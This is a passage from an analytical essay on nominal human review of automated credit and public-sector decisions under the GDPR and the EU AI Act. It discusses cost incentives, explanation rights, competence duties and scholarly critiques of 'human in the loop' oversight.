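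Damages could still become expensive for a bank if many people claimed them. The court in Bayreuth awarded €3,000 against a credit agency. Paying that amount to 262 people a year would cancel the bank's savings from hollow review, and 262 is fewer than one in a hundred of the 36,000 people it would refuse each year in the example. Consumer organisations can bring such claims together, and since July 2026 the EU's rules on representative actions have also covered breaches of the AI Act. They would still need evidence that the reviews were hollow.

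Article 86 of the AI Act may help applicants get an explanation. They can demand one from the deployer if it based a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision significantly affected them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the deployer must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The applicant does not have to show that the decision was solely automated, so a bank cannot avoid explaining a loan decision by showing that a loan officer was involved.

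The right in Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it may therefore have limited practical effect alongside the equivalent right in the GDPR. But the two rights complement each other when review is hollow, because the applicant can rely on Article 86 if the bank says that a person decided, and on the GDPR if it admits that the software did.

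A bank could still answer that "the score supported our officer's assessment", which would tell the applicant very little. The consumer organisation BEUC wants official guidelines to prevent this. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) proposes that an explanation should let people recognise a breach of the Act, such as a lack of effective human oversight, and then complain to the market surveillance authority. A deployer that refused to explain would have to give reasons by a short deadline. A useful guideline would require the bank to state what the loan officer considered besides the score.

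Article 86 is of little use for now. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026, which the amendments did not change. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk apply only from December 2027, so an applicant would struggle to rely on the right before then. People whose bank uses an older, unchanged system may not have the right even then, because the exemption for such systems covers the deployer's obligations generally. Article 86 is also not on the list of provisions that carry the €15 million maximum fine.

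### What a nominal human is worth

Under the GDPR, a bank may gain more by calling its process human than by automating it openly. Suppose the bank let its software refuse 3,000 people a month and 5% of them asked for human intervention, the share of patients Cigna expected to appeal. At half an hour each, those 150 monthly reviews would cost €36,000 a year, only €23,000 more than the hollow reviews in the first table.

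The nominal reviewer is therefore useful to the bank mainly for legal reasons. If the bank can pass off a ten-second click as a human decision, it avoids the conditions that Article 22 sets for decisions it admits are automated. For eleven cents per file, it also gets a log with a person's name next to every refusal.

Under the AI Act, a company can use a human who reviews decisions in name only to support a claim that its software only prepares decisions and is therefore not high-risk. This would not work for credit scoring, but if the authorities accepted the claim for a tool that sorts documents, the company would not have to assign competent overseers.

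Legislators nearly created another incentive of this kind. The EU planned a directive to make it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI, but later withdrew it. Wilson and colleagues point out that the proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role, which would have encouraged companies to say they had a "human in the loop".

Making it easier to automate decisions would reduce the demand for nominal reviewers, but it could also weaken real reviewers. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* criticises the Commission's proposed changes to Article 22, warning that a company could design its service around automated decisions and then call automation necessary for the contract, reducing human intervention to a formality.

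### Flawed systems and convenient operators

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted solely automated decisions, others stressed that officials could depart from an algorithm, and others required meaningful human input. Green's fundamental objection was that all of them assumed people could oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggested that they mostly could not.

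Green concluded that such a policy can be worse than useless, because it makes flawed algorithms look legitimate and helps those who chose them to escape responsibility. An agency that might hesitate to let a flawed algorithm decide about people can adopt it anyway because an official will check each result. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the company that sold it can say the official was responsible. The UK Home Office defended its visa tool in much this way, by insisting that officials made the decisions.

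The experiments described earlier only partly support Green. Clinicians who read knee scans with AI advice missed about a third of the AI's errors but did better than the AI alone, so the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong. But Green's argument about legitimacy depends only on organisations introducing systems without knowing whether their own reviewers can catch the errors, and neither the GDPR nor the AI Act expressly requires them to find out.

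Green proposed that an agency should have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm.

This would change the bank's calculation, because it could not use the software until it had tested its officers. But Green wrote about governments, and a public vote on every lender's credit model would be impractical. A financial supervisor could give the approval instead, as supervisors already approve the internal models that large banks use to calculate their capital. The approval would have to expire after a few years, since officers can lose their skills and a bank can raise its daily targets once it has permission.

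In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared human operators to the part of a car that is designed to crumple in a crash to protect the driver. An operator can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

The fatal crash of Uber's test car in Arizona shows that a human overseer can be convicted while the company avoids charges, even when the company is partly at fault. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. The safety driver, who had been watching a television show, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Yet federal accident investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to stop them from becoming complacent.

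A loan officer faces less legal risk, because the applicant's claims under the GDPR are against the bank. But the bank's log records who approved the refusal, and a manager who set the target of 160 files a day can still blame the officer for missing a mistake. Protection from reprisal for overriding a system would not clearly help this officer, who is blamed for failing to override it.

Wilson and colleagues also criticise the phrase "human in the loop". They call it "humanwashing" when people use the phrase to make a system look good, much as companies use "greenwashing" to look environmentally friendly. In robotics, they explain, there is a real control loop in which the machine sends information to a controller and receives instructions back. Systems that make decisions about people usually have no such loop, so readers cannot learn from the phrase what the human can see or change. They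 advise readers to ask what effect the human has and whether there is evidence of it.

The paper does not measure how common humanwashing is, but the advice is sound. If a bank's website promises that "a person reviews every application", a customer could ask how many applications that person reviews in a day.

### How competence duties could change the calculation

Supporters of competence rules can reply that even an imperfect duty gives regulators and courts a standard to apply. Levitina (2024), in *Los seres humanos en la toma de decisiones automatizada*, points out that the GDPR holds organisations responsible for human intervention but sets no quality requirements for it. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, by contrast, an authority can check a bank's arrangements against a list that includes competence, training, authority and support.

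This could increase the chance of detection, because an authority may need little more than the number of decisions and the number of hours a bank paid for to show that it failed to support its officers. A bank that made 10,000 decisions with 28 hours of officers' time would find it hard to defend itself. To show that Article 22 covers a refusal, by contrast, somebody has to establish that the officer did not really assess the file.

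The duty also makes it harder to shift blame, because it falls on the deployer. If the bank blamed a wrong refusal on the officer's failure to understand the score, it would be admitting that it assigned someone without the necessary competence. It would have a stronger case for blaming the officer if it had first provided good training and plenty of time.

The duty should force organisations to spend money on oversight, but they may spend it on training instead of time for review. Twenty hours of training for twelve officers would cost the bank €9,600 in working time, whereas giving them ten minutes per file would cost €787,000 a year more than hollow review. If authorities accept certificates as proof of compliance, the bank will buy the training and keep the daily target. Levitina proposes that organisations set performance standards for their human decision-makers and continuously evaluate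 how well human control works. A bank that did this would notice if the training made no difference.

Regulators can tighten the duty without new legislation. The Commission's future guidelines on Article 26 could state that an overseer's workload must leave enough time to read the file. Member states must take such guidelines into account in their rules on penalties. Authorities could also audit reviewers by planting errors in their cases and checking whether they catch them. Either measure would give organisations more reason to staff real review than a higher maximum fine would, because the existing maximum is already large compared with the cost of staff.

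The fundamental rights impact assessment that the bank must complete under Article 27 of the AI Act may also give it a reason to staff real review. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the duty also covers public bodies and private providers of public services. A private employer that uses recruitment software generally does not have to complete an assessment.

The assessment is weaker than Green's proposal because the bank only has to notify the authority of the results, not wait for approval. The bank must describe its human oversight but does not have to prove that it works. Since the 2026 amendments, it can refer to its data protection impact assessment or copy relevant parts of it, so an over-optimistic description of the loan officers' work could end up in both documents. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, FRA (2025), interviewed providers, deployers and experts,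 and found that many of those who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess such risks systematically.

In *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*, Gill-Pedro (2025) argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum for public-sector deployers, and that member states can require stricter scrutiny before a system goes into use. On that reading, a country could require its employment service to show that its advisers catch a reasonable share of wrong jobseeker scores before introducing the scoring system. The argument concerns public bodies, so it is less certain that a country could impose the same condition on a private bank.
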